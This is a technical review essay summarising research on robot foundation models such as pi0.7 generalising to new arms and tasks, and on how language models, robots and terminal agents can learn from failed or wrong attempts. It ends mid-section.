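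The four models that Nasiriany and colleagues tested in simulation completed between 0.7% and 4.4% of new tasks when given no demonstrations of them. π0.7 usually succeeds 60% to 80% of the time on its own unseen tasks, but the two sets of tasks are not comparable. Some of the simulated tasks have as many as 15 stages, and the best model completed only 9.6% of the multi-skill tasks it had trained on, while π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks. A new task, or a familiar task on a new robot, therefore typically raises π0.7's failure rate from less than 10% to between 20% and 40%.

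### Folding shirts with different arms

Ai and colleagues collected most of their laundry data on a small robot with two light arms. They then tested whether π0.7 could fold shirts with a pair of long, heavy industrial UR5e arms, for which they had no laundry data. For comparison, they recruited ten of their most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice at steering robots. None had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms before, and each made three attempts without a warm-up.

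The operators succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and π0.7 in 80%. On a finer measure, which gives points for each fold and for the final result, the operators scored slightly higher, 90.9% against 85.6%. With thirty attempts, the standard error on the operators' success rate is about 7 points, so there could be a real difference despite the near tie. The operators would also presumably improve after three attempts. Still, π0.7 did a delicate job about as well as skilled people on their first tries, using a robot on which that job had never been recorded.

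Operators of the small robot usually approach the cloth with a tilted gripper, but π0.7 lowered the UR5e's gripper vertically, which suits the larger arms better, so it was not simply replaying the small robot's movements. It may have learned the vertical grasp from other tasks, since its training data included UR5e recordings of jobs such as putting a pouch in a backpack. In that case, only the combination of robot and task was new. The 80% figure comes from the version that used subgoal images, which improved folding substantially. Part of the transfer may therefore come from the image generator, which can show how a half-folded shirt should look between unfamiliar grippers.

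Transfer also depends on how different the robot being tested is from the robots that recorded the task. Physical Intelligence's older model π0.5 could set a table on a robot that had not recorded the task, when several other kinds of robot had. It did very poorly when the only recordings came from UR5e arms and the test used a much smaller two-armed robot. π0.6 and π0.7 both handled that change well. π0.7 did better than π0.6 on a harder test, putting shirts into a bag with a single UR5e arm after training on recordings from the small robot. Two-armed robots hold the bag open with one arm, so the single arm needed another method. π0.7 used the arm's longer reach to drop the shirts in from above.

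### Coaching

Longer new jobs are still too hard for π0.7 if it is told only what the job is. Ai and colleagues found that a person could talk it through them with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". This works because the model follows instructions well, including some that reverse a familiar task. With coaching, it loaded an air fryer, emptied one and toasted a bagel far more successfully than the company's earlier models.

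In a coached attempt, the person decides what to do next and notices when a step is finished, and the robot works out how to move. Success therefore shows that the robot can carry out the individual steps on a new appliance, but not that it could have planned the job.

The team then used the coaching sessions to train a second model that issues the instructions. With this model in place of the coach, the robot did five such jobs about as well as before. Nobody had to record any new movements, so teaching by coaching takes little effort. But the system had now been trained on the order of steps for those jobs, so its success without a coach doesn't show that it could handle another new job alone.

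### Learning from people's hands

Robots can also learn from recordings of human bodies, and people are much easier to record than robots. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) treated human hands as one more type of robot arm. People wore cameras while doing chores, software worked out the positions of their hands, and the researchers trained π0.5 on equal parts of these recordings and related robot data. Each test included something that appeared only in the human recordings.

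Adding the human recordings raised success at tidying a spice rack in a new kitchen from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser in a new bedroom from 25% to 50%. The score for clearing unfamiliar objects from a table rose from 53% to 63%. In a fourth test, the robot data showed eggs being placed in cartons, but only the human recordings showed them being sorted by colour. Adding these recordings raised sorting accuracy from 57%, little better than chance, to 78%. The human recordings used for all four tests totalled 14 hours.

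The gains from human recordings depended on the model's pretraining. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models pretrained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the combinations of scene and task in their robot data. The recordings did not help the models at 0% and 25%, but clearly helped those at 75% and 100%. Adding data from other kinds of robot increased the benefit further.

Egg sorting shows the effect most clearly. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) reports that performance stopped improving after about 60% of the pretraining data when the model had no human recordings, but kept rising when it had them. The additional robot data made the model better at learning sorting from people, though it did not itself teach the robot to sort eggs. The paper also reports that models with little pretraining represented human and robot recordings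 quite separately, while the representations overlapped in broadly trained models. This fits the idea that varied data lead a model to represent a task in a way that doesn't depend on whether a human or a robot performs it. However, the larger fractions of the pretraining data presumably contained more recordings as well as more combinations, so volume may have contributed.

Pretraining data for robots may not need to come from robots. The company Generalist pretrained its model GEN-1 on half a million hours of recordings from devices that people wore, with no robot data. After about an hour of robot data for each task, it succeeded 99% of the time on three jobs, including folding boxes and packing phones. The company's previous model averaged 64% on these jobs, and a version of that model without pretraining averaged 19%. GEN-1 also had other improvements, including reinforcement learning.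 Because it was trained on every job it was tested on, its results show how quickly a broadly trained model can learn a simple task on a new body, not whether it can do the task without that training.

Human video also seems to teach wrist movements better than finger movements. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from about 18 hours to 1,850. Errors in predicting where a robot's wrist should go fell by 10% to 20%, but predictions of finger positions did not consistently improve. Small errors in tracking fingers on video may hide the detail that a robot needs, and robot fingers may have to move differently from human ones. After further training in a simulated kitchen, the success rate of one type of model rose from 38.3% to 43.8% and that of another from 39.6% to 45.4%, but with 240 attempts per model, either gain could be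 due to chance.

Yuan and colleagues also compared video from a single collection with a similar amount from several. The single collection gave wrist errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as large. They note that the robot training also differed between the two conditions, so the difference in errors can't be attributed entirely to the variety of the video.

### Which other data helps

In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training Large Behavior Models*, Lin, Arora and colleagues directly compared several kinds of additional data. They trained 89 policies, starting from 523 hours of demonstrations on the robots they wanted to improve, and tested them in 58,000 simulated attempts and 2,835 real ones.

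Four additions to the training data improved performance on unseen tasks: pictures paired with text, written descriptions of the robot's own movements, written descriptions of human videos, and demonstrations from other robots. The other robots' data helped most in a first round of training, before the model was specialized for its own robot. Combining all four improved performance further, and the policy trained this way succeeded in 72.6% of attempts at unseen simulated tasks.

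Converting the robot's movements into a sequence of symbols that the model could predict like words gave no significant benefit, and one version worsened performance on unseen tasks. Training on codes that a program had inferred from changes between video frames helped when robot data was scarce, but the advantage faded as robot data increased. This may explain why smaller studies have found such codes useful.

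None of the additions significantly changed performance on familiar tasks, so testing only those tasks would have made the extra data seem worthless.

The unseen tasks used familiar objects and surroundings, and some mainly tested whether the robot understood the request, for example by asking it to pick out red food. Training on pictures and text unsurprisingly helped with that, but it also helped with physical skill. Lin and colleagues gave the combined model 200 demonstrations of each of three long, fiddly jobs, and it completed 90.2% of the work on average. A model pretrained only on robot data did worse with the same demonstrations, mostly because it lacked precision; for example, it often failed to get a cap onto a bottle.

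### What counts as a new task

According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM like generalization flaws included*, the team searched π0.7's training data and found only two episodes with an air fryer. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can figure out tasks* reports that in one, a different robot pushed the fryer shut, and in the other, yet another robot put a plastic bottle inside. Together, the episodes cover two of the main steps of the job, but neither shows all of it. A company researcher said it was "very hard to track down where the knowledge is coming from".

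Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain which tasks are new, because their dataset is so large and varied that related skills may appear in it under another label or incidentally during some other task. They suggest that the model may mostly be "remixing" what it has learned, but say that this is the essence of compositional generalization. They argue that it makes little practical difference whether a behaviour is truly new or a new combination of familiar parts, as long as nobody has to collect data for each task.

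That answer is reasonable for someone who only wants a sweet potato cooked, but it is less helpful for predicting which task will fail next, because that depends on which parts of its training data the model needs and how closely they have to match the new task. Pulling out an air fryer's basket is much like opening a drawer, and the data probably contain many drawers. If π0.7 relies on that resemblance, it may struggle with an appliance that opens in an unfamiliar way, even if the rest of the task is easy.

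Researchers could test this as others did with CLIP, by removing the closest matches from the training data and retraining. They could train one version of π0.7 without the two air-fryer episodes, and another without those or any episodes showing drawers or toaster ovens. This looks feasible, since Ai and colleagues have already retrained the model on reduced data several times for other experiments.

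## What wrong answers teach a language model

A language model that practises mathematics gets many problems wrong, and developers who use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually discard those attempts. Researchers have instead used reinforcement learning (RL) to train models to avoid their wrong answers, and SFT to train models to imitate entire wrong solutions. In one study, imitating wrong solutions improved performance outside mathematics more than imitating right ones did.

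### Pushing away from wrong answers

In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer. Suppose a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1. For a question x, training then tries to raise the average reward:

average reward = (sum of π(y | x) over right answers y) − (sum of π(y | x) over wrong answers y)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (June 2025) trained models on each part of this objective separately in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They call raising the first sum "positive sample reinforcement" and lowering the second "negative sample reinforcement".

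Suppose a model has three options for its next token, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It picks the first, and its answer turns out to be wrong. The model computes a score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities, so training works by changing the scores. If p is the probability of the penalized option and q is the probability of another option, the changes are proportional to:

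penalized option: −p(1 − p)

each other option: +pq

| Option | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after one full step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (penalized) | 0.600 | −0.24 | 0.504 |
| Second | 0.300 | +0.18 | 0.383 |
| Third | 0.100 | +0.06 | 0.113 |

The second option's score rises three times as much as the third's because it was three times as likely to begin with. A penalty doesn't show which option is right, so the probability goes mostly to options the model already rated more likely. If p is close to 1, the change is tiny. This protects basic grammar, since the probability of a comma that the model rated 99% likely barely changes, but it also makes confident mistakes slow to correct.

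Rewarding the first option would reverse the signs. The second option would then lose 0.18, even if it also led to a right answer.

The two parts of the objective, rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones, would change the model in exactly the same way if averaged over every answer it could give, because the probabilities of right and wrong answers add up to 1. They differ in practice because the model learns from a few sampled answers at a time. With rewards alone, a right answer that is sampled becomes more likely to be sampled and rewarded again, while right answers that are never sampled lose probability. Penalties are less prone to this because each one makes the wrong answer less likely to be sampled again.

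### Training on penalties alone

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem. They measured pass@k, the share of test problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 shows how many problems the model can solve at all.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
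|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training a model only by penalizing wrong answers raised its single-attempt accuracy almost as much as GRPO, a common RL method, without lowering pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts. Training only by rewarding correct answers also raised single-attempt accuracy, but the model could no longer solve some problems that it had previously solved within 256 attempts.

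The gains on MATH are weak evidence that the model learned any mathematics, because even random rewards raise this model's score on such problems. Comparing training on rewards with training on penalties is more informative, since both started from the same model. The model is less likely to have memorized answers to AIME 2025, but its rise from 46.7% to 53.3% there amounts to only two more correct answers.

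A second experiment suggests that penalties mostly bring out abilities that a model already has. Qwen3-4B can answer directly or reason at length first, and Zhu and colleagues trained it in the direct mode. Penalties raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0, close to the 94.5 it gets in its reasoning mode, while rewards alone brought no improvement.

Performance also declined noticeably when the researchers trained on penalties for hundreds of steps. The version that kept right answers at a tenth of the weight did not show this decline.

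### Why models need both

In December 2025, Tang, Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that whether penalties alone work depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, only rewarding right answers or only penalizing wrong ones improved the reward during training, but less than doing both. On a model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, doing only one of them did damage.

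When trained with rewards alone, Qwen3-8B-Base gave shorter and shorter answers until it was guessing the result without any working. With penalties alone, it sometimes produced garbled text. The three-option example shows how this can happen. If training keeps penalizing the first two options, only the third is left, and it may be nonsense. A real model has many thousands of such unlikely tokens.

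Tang and colleagues also varied the weights of the two parts on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The ratio of the weights mattered much more than their absolute sizes, and results were best when right answers counted half as much as wrong ones.

There is some evidence that heavier penalties help outside mathematics. Tang and colleagues trained all three models on mathematics and tested them on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Zhu and colleagues' weighted method beat DAPO, a refined form of GRPO, by 1.2 to 1.6 points on the science questions and 0.7 to 1.4 points on programming. These differences are small, and for each method Tang and colleagues reported scores from the saved version of the model that did best on average across the tests. They gave no scores from before training, so the results do not measure how much the mathematics training transferred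 to science or programming.

Some wrong answers are more useful to penalize than others. A fixed penalty, unlike GRPO, still has an effect when every answer in a group is wrong. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) proposes penalizing these groups most heavily where the model is still uncertain and has plausible alternatives. *Turning Failures into Value* (2026) reports that reusing random old failures does not work because they are too varied, and favours failures that closely resemble right solutions. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) argues that creating an artificial failure by swapping a right solution's final answer for a wrong one penalizes sound reasoning. Its method has the model write a complete wrong solution instead.

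### Imitating wrong solutions

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) used SFT to make models imitate wrong solutions in *Learning from Mistakes*. They had a teacher model, Qwen3-8B, solve problems from OpenMathReasoning, a large mathematics collection. They labelled a solution right if its final answer matched the collection's reference answer, and wrong if it didn't. They then trained separate copies of five smaller or older models on about 3,600 solutions, either all right or all wrong, going through the data 20 times.

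They tested the models on mathematics and on three general tests: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to medicine; a harder version called MMLU-Pro; and BBH, a mixture of reasoning tasks. The averages were:

| Model | Mathematics, after right solutions | Mathematics, after wrong solutions | General, before training | General, after right solutions | General, after wrong solutions |
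|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 24.1 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 53.2 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 23.1 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

In mathematics, neither training on wrong solutions nor training on correct ones was consistently better. On the general tests, every model scored 10 to 15 points higher after training on wrong solutions than after training on correct ones. Tests of planning and medicine showed the same pattern, though the gaps were mostly smaller. The general tests are long and the result appeared in five models, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

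Tian and colleagues offer a three-part explanation. First, a wrong solution often contains many sound steps. In one of their examples, the teacher works out a car's average speed from a graph and gets 64 miles per hour instead of 32 because it reads each unit on the scale as 40 miles instead of 20. But it correctly counts the hours, recognizes that the graph shows cumulative distance, and divides distance by time.

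Second, Tian and colleagues argue that wrong solutions are more varied, which pushes a model to learn what is useful across many kinds of error. Third, models fit the wrong solutions more slowly, which may keep them from overfitting to shortcuts that work only in mathematics. The models trained on wrong solutions also remained less certain of their next token while reasoning, and used words such as "wait" and "maybe" more often. The researchers interpret this as the models exploring more possibilities before settling on an answer.

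### Sound steps and real errors

There is good independent evidence for the first part. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small models on solutions written by a larger one, Gemma-2-27B. They read ten of its wrong solutions and judged that six had only minor faults. They also read ten with right final answers and found four fundamentally flawed.

They then mixed correct solutions with deliberately bad ones, full of made-up formulas and false lemmas, and trained Gemma-2-2B on the mixtures. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 23% with only correct solutions, 18% when a quarter were bad, 14% when half were bad, and 8% when all were bad. The model scored 12% before this training, so training on only bad solutions made it worse. Training on ordinary wrong solutions raised its accuracy to 19%, which suggests that the model benefits from the correct parts of a wrong solution.

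Chandra and colleagues trained three models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A program can check each answer exactly, which makes the comparison between right and wrong solutions clean. The models scored between 0.34 and 0.38 after training on right solutions, and between 0.16 and 0.21 after training on wrong ones. They had scored zero without examples, so the wrong solutions taught them something, though part of it may have been the rules for writing an answer, which every chosen solution followed. The researchers did not test transfer to other subjects.

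The source of the wrong solutions also matters. Their models learned from a more capable one. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), RL rewarded a model for reproducing its own wrong answers. The model quickly became overconfident, its reasoning got shorter and its accuracy fell.

### How many of the wrong solutions were wrong?

The second part of Tian and colleagues' explanation, about varied errors, has a serious problem. They asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to sort 3,660 wrong mathematics solutions by type of error, and it put 2,599 of them (71%) in a class called "Evaluation System". The prompt in the paper's appendix lists only two kinds of error in this class: "Incorrect Ground Truth", where the reference answer is wrong, and "Correct Answer Parsing Error", where the solution's answer is right but the checking program misread it.

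If Gemini judged correctly, most of the solutions labeled wrong were actually right. That would explain why models learned mathematics about as well from them as from the others. Only 1,061 solutions had faults of their own, most often a misunderstanding of the problem, and just 27 had calculation errors.

The reference answers plausibly contain some errors, given how the collection's developers obtained them. In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) took problems from an online forum and used a language model to extract the answers from the discussion. For about 350,000 of the 540,000 problems, they had no extracted answer or had converted a proof into a question with an answer. For each of these, they used the most common answer among several model-written solutions.

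Gemini may have labeled the reference answer as wrong too readily, especially when a solution was long and confident, and Tian and colleagues do not report having people check its labels. But even if half of the 2,599 labels were mistaken, more than a third of the solutions marked wrong would still be correct.

Mislabelling does not explain why these solutions helped more on general tests. They may have come from different problems than the right solutions did. Tian and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, but they do not describe matching them by problem. Solutions that fail an automatic check probably come more often from hard or unusual problems, or from problems whose answers are expressions or phrases instead of plain numbers. The wrong solutions may therefore have covered a broader set of problems, in which case the advantage came from that breadth and not from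 the errors.

Right solutions do tend to resemble each other more. *RLCSD* (2026), a paper on another training method for reasoning models, notes that right solutions converge on a few standard strategies, while wrong ones fail in many different ways. But if varied errors were the main reason for the advantage of wrong solutions, that advantage should be at least as large where real errors are more common. Tian and colleagues repeated the experiment with solutions to MMLU questions, and Gemini put only 23% of the wrong ones in the "Evaluation System" class and 47% under errors of logic. Wrong solutions then beat right ones by an average of only 2 points on mathematics, and had no advantage in the two largest models.

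The evidence on overfitting is mixed. When trained on right solutions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 30.3 on MMLU-Pro after 5 passes through the data and 32.7 after 20, both above its original 26.6. Gradual overfitting should have lowered its general scores as training went on. The copy trained on wrong solutions had already reached 44.0 after 5 passes, so whatever caused the gap between the two must have happened early.

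### Lost answer format

A model can also lose marks on a multiple-choice test because it does not answer with a letter. Moshkov and colleagues removed all multiple-choice questions from OpenMathReasoning, so neither the right nor the wrong solutions gave the models practice at this. If nearly all the right solutions ended in a number and the wrong ones ended in more varied ways, training on the right ones would be more likely to weaken a model's habit of choosing a letter.

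The untrained Llama model's scores show how much format can matter. It got 66.5 on MMLU but only 0.5 on MMLU-Pro and 2.3 on HeadQA, a multiple-choice test of medical knowledge. Random guessing would have scored much higher on the last two, so the checker probably could not read most of its answers. Part of Llama's large gain in the general average must therefore come from learning to format its answers. On MMLU, where its format already worked, the score fell to 62.1 after training on wrong solutions and to 42.0 after training on right ones. A few thousand correct mathematics solutions seem unlikely to have erased that much knowledge of law and medicine.

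The Qwen results complicate this explanation. Training on wrong solutions beat training on right ones by 14 to 21 points on MMLU-Pro but by only 1 to 3 points on HeadQA. Both tests are multiple-choice, so a general loss of the format should have hurt scores on both. The cause could be narrower. Many MMLU-Pro questions require a calculation, and a model trained on mathematics might give the resulting number and omit the letter. HeadQA has fewer such questions.

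Researchers could check this without training any more models, by having people regrade a few hundred of the models' MMLU-Pro answers and accept a correct value in place of the option letter. If the gap mostly disappeared, training on wrong solutions had preserved the models' answer format. If the gap remained, the training had probably improved their reasoning.

### Training on all the solutions

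A developer can keep both the right and the wrong solutions. After training on an equal mix of the two, Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.6 on the general tests, almost the same as after training on wrong solutions alone. It scored 52.7 on mathematics.

Tian and colleagues improved on the plain mix with a method called GLOW (gain-based loss weighting), which gives more weight to solutions that the model is learning slowly. After each pass through the data, every solution gets a new weight:

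weight = α × (1 − σ(βΔ))

Δ is how much the model's error in predicting that solution has fallen since the previous pass, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses α and β. With α = 1 and β = 12, a solution whose error has not changed gets a weight of 0.50, and one whose error has fallen by 0.1 gets 0.23. The method never uses the labels that mark solutions as right or wrong, so mistakes in the reference answers do not affect it directly. In a test on Qwen2.5-3B, up to about 80% of the solutions with the highest weights early in training were labelled wrong.

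Qwen2.5-7B trained with GLOW scored 55.2 on mathematics and 67.3 on the general tests. The general score is only about a point higher than with wrong solutions alone, so most of the improvement outside mathematics came simply from including the rejected solutions. GLOW also seemed to prepare the model better for later RL. After the same RL training on school mathematics problems, the MMLU score rose from 74.0 to 76.5 for the model trained with GLOW, and from 72.2 to 72.8 for the model trained on the plain mix.

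## What failed attempts teach robots and software agents

Imitating wrong mathematics solutions can help a language model, partly because many of their steps are sound. A robot's failed attempts also contain sound steps, but copying the mistakes does more harm because each mistake changes the situation the robot faces at the next step. Suppose a task has four delicate steps, and at each one a quarter of the recorded actions are mistakes that ruin the attempt. A policy that faithfully reproduces these records will complete all four steps with probability 0.75⁴, or about 32%. Training only on the successes avoids this, but it discards 68% of the attempts, including any sound steps before the mistake.

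Training a policy to avoid everything in a failed attempt also discourages the good steps in it. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*, note that such penalties are hard to tune in imitation learning without distorting the policy. Penalties are easier to use in RL on mathematics problems because the model keeps making new attempts, so a good step that becomes less likely after a failure can become more likely again after a later success. Developers with only a fixed set of recorded attempts need other ways to use the failures.

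### Labelling speed, quality and mistakes

The robot model π0.7 can train on poor attempts because its training data has labels for speed, quality and mistakes. People score the quality and mark the mistakes. The labels let Ai and colleagues ask the model for good work at run time, including a speed that only about 15% of the recorded attempts at the task reached.

Suppose half the records of a robot folding shirts are good and half are poor. The robot grips the shirt by a corner 90% of the time in the good records and 30% in the poor ones. Without quality labels, a model trained on all of them learns to grip the corner 60% of the time. With labels, it can learn the two habits separately and grip the corner 90% of the time when asked for high quality. The poor records still add information about how cloth moves and what the cameras see.

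Ai and colleagues tested this on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the human operators' attempts by speed and neatness, then trained models from scratch on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the attempts and on all of them, both with and without labels. With labels, performance kept improving as the dataset grew, even though its average quality fell. Without labels, adding the lower-ranked attempts could make the model worse.

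Many of those lower-ranked attempts may have been slow or untidy successes, so the test is better evidence about poor demonstrations than about outright failures. In another experiment, on making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, the team removed from the training data all the attempts that earlier models had made during testing. Performance fell, especially the number of successes per hour. But those attempts included successes by models that RL had specialized for these tasks, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing failures. Both experiments also used familiar tasks, so they don't show how much the labels contributed to π0.7's success with new arms and new tasks.

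### Changing the goal

A failed attempt to reach one place is a successful route to wherever it ended. Suppose a robot on a floor marked in squares starts at (0, 0) and has to reach (3, 0). It moves right, up and up again, and ends at (1, 2). The attempt failed, but it shows how to reach three other squares:

| Position | Move | Squares the robot later reached |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Right | (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2) |
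| (1, 0) | Up | (1, 1), (1, 2) |
| (1, 1) | Up | (1, 2) |

In goal relabelling, for each move, any square reached afterwards can serve as the goal of a correct example, so three moves give six examples. An attempt with T moves gives T(T + 1)/2 examples, or 1,275 for 50 moves, and nobody has to judge any of them. But relabelling drops the original goal, and with it the evidence that going up from (1, 0) is a poor way to reach (3, 0).

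Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, keep the evidence that an attempt missed its original goal. Their network estimates the chance that a move from a given position leads to a given goal. For each relabelled goal, training pushes the estimate for the recorded move towards 1. For the original goal, it pushes the estimate towards a score between 0 and 1 for how close the attempt came. If (1, 2) scores 0.1 for closeness to (3, 0), all three moves become less likely choices the next time the goal is (3, 0). The first move, to the right, was sensible. Its estimate is lowered less because later moves count for more, and successful attempts that begin the same way can restore it.

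The system learns the closeness score from its own travels. It treats positions it visited within a few steps of each other as close, and most other pairs as far apart. Two spots on opposite sides of a wall therefore count as distant even if they are centimetres apart.

In a simulated room with an obstacle, combining relabelling with negative examples worked better than using either alone. With only relabelling, the system got stuck, and with only negative examples, it learned slowly. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues first trained the system to go right whatever the goal. Relabelling alone could not correct this habit, because it counted every trip to the right as a success at reaching something on the right. With the negative examples, the system recovered almost completely. In a third test, the goals moved without warning from one room to the diagonally opposite one, and after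 further training the system got as close to its new goals as it had to the old ones.

The tasks were small and simulated, and the system could directly observe their goals, such as a position. Relabelling a failed attempt with the goal it did reach is less useful when nobody would want that outcome. A robot that topples a plate, for example, has only shown how to topple plates. But a software agent that cancels an order when it should have changed the address has still produced a good example of cancelling an order.

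### Copying failures at the command line

Software agents can sometimes learn from failed attempts by plain imitation. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, turned questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow into tasks for an agent that types commands into a computer terminal. Stronger models attempted the tasks, and the researchers trained two smaller models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, to imitate them. They then tested the smaller models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of terminal tasks:

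| Attempts imitated | Number | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, successful | 8,100 | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, successful | 8,100 | 10.5% | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, failed | 2,500 | 3.5% | 16.1% |

Training the 32B model on 2,500 failures from DeepSeek-V3.2 helped about as much as training it on 8,100 successes from a different teacher. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the better teacher, so this doesn't show that failures are as useful as successes. Training on DeepSeek-V3.2's successes gave a score 4.5 points higher than training on its failures, but there were more than three times as many successes. The 8B model gained only one point from the failures.

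Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between the teachers to how often they inspect things before acting. The researchers measured the share of actions that followed a check of the relevant file or folder, such as running a script after reading it. The share was about 14% in DeepSeek's failures and 13% in its successes, but only 2.5% in Claude's successes. When the researchers instructed Claude to inspect things first, its share rose to 6.6%, and the 32B model trained on its attempts improved from 15.4% to 19.5%. An agent can learn this habit from a failed attempt, since reading a file first is good practice even if the later edit is wrong.

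The researchers also tested whether the benefit came from seeing the teacher recover from errors. They kept only 1,700 tasks that every teacher had solved without an error message. Training on DeepSeek's attempts at these tasks still brought the 32B model to 19.1%, close to the 20.6% it reached with nearly five times as many attempts. Recoveries therefore contributed little here, at least when the attempts ended in success.

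### Predicting how an attempt will end

Failures can also train a system that judges attempts instead of making them. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, built a predictor called Precog-RM for this purpose. It turns the actions and observations of an attempt into a single point in a space of 128 dimensions. For a new task, it needs a few labelled attempts, usually four successes and four failures, and finds the average point of each group. It then scores another attempt by its distance from the two averages:

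chance of success = e^(−d₁) / (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂))

Here d₁ is the distance to the average success and d₂ is the distance to the average failure. If d₁ is 1 and d₂ is 2, the predicted chance of success is 73%.

The training data came from three language models and three benchmarks, which cover customer service, calls to software functions, and medical diagnosis. Gill and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that the predictor ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. On new tasks attempted by a model that was not in the training data, accuracy averaged 0.795 after training on attempts by one other model and 0.835 after training on attempts by two. It was about 0.86 when the training data included the tested model. The researchers credit the improvement from adding a second model to the variety of models, since both attempted the same set of tasks. But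 the second model also added more attempts, so the larger amount of data may have helped.

Adding benchmarks did not have the same effect. Whether the predictor had trained on one benchmark or two, it did no better on a benchmark left out of training than an untrained network with random weights. In a preliminary run, training on customer service raised accuracy there from 0.826 to 0.906 but lowered it on the other two benchmarks from 0.740 to 0.687, which is negative transfer. This makes sense if the signs of trouble depend on the subject. Refunding an order without looking it up is a bad sign in a shop, but a medical interview has no obvious equivalent. However, three benchmarks are too few to tell whether training on dozens would reveal signs that apply everywhere.

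Such a predictor can still save work within its own domain. Gill and colleagues used theirs during RL on customer-service tasks to stop attempts whose outcome already looked clear. One version cut computation by 47%. The resulting agent solved 31.9% of test tasks, compared with 35.0% after ordinary training, but this difference was within the variation between runs. Park and colleagues apply the same idea to robots. Their planner learns from successes and failures to estimate whether a subgoal, such as picking up a spoon, will lead to success, and it drops unpromising plans before the robot moves.

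### When simple labels do not help

The labels that worked for π0.7 might suggest that any robot model can use failures once it is told which attempts they are. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF*, found otherwise. They designed 40 simulated tasks with hidden traps, such as a transparent lid on a box that is supposed to receive a cube. General-purpose AI models steered a robot arm through the tasks, and the researchers used the recordings to train two robot models, π0.5 and DM0.5-MEM. They added "Outcome: success" or "Outcome: failure" to each instruction, and asked for success in the test. Each model had three tries at 31 new arrangements of the training tasks:

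| Model | Solved after training on successes | Solved after adding labelled failures |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 30,000 training updates | 5 | 3 |
| π0.5, 50,000 training updates | 7 | 2 |
| DM0.5-MEM | 6 | 1 |

The numbers are small, but all three fell, and the models also solved fewer of the 62 arrangements used in training. Xie and colleagues did not isolate the cause. They point out that total training stayed the same, so each failure replaced a success. That may not explain the whole drop, because training on successes alone for 50,000 updates instead of 30,000 made little difference.

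The labels were also much less detailed than π0.7's. Each was a single word for a recording that averages about 1,950 steps. In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the record of a failed attempt and let it start again. It succeeded 43% of the time without knowing the hidden cause and 93% of the time when they revealed it, which shows how much detail about a failure can matter to a system that reasons.

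Robots can learn from failures with simpler labels and a smaller dataset than π0.7's. *Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) also started from π0.5 and sorted attempts only into successes and failures. It gave the model two movement generators, one trained on the successes and one on the failures. When the robot acts, the system steers away from the failure generator's proposal with a strength of α(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two proposals and α is a constant. The strength is zero when the proposals point in the same direction, as they often do while the arm is still reaching for an object, and rises to 2α when they point in opposite directions.

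Zheng and colleagues used some failures in another way too. They let the robot fail, then had a planning program find a way to complete the task, and added these corrected attempts to the successes. The success rates on unfamiliar objects or cluttered tables were:

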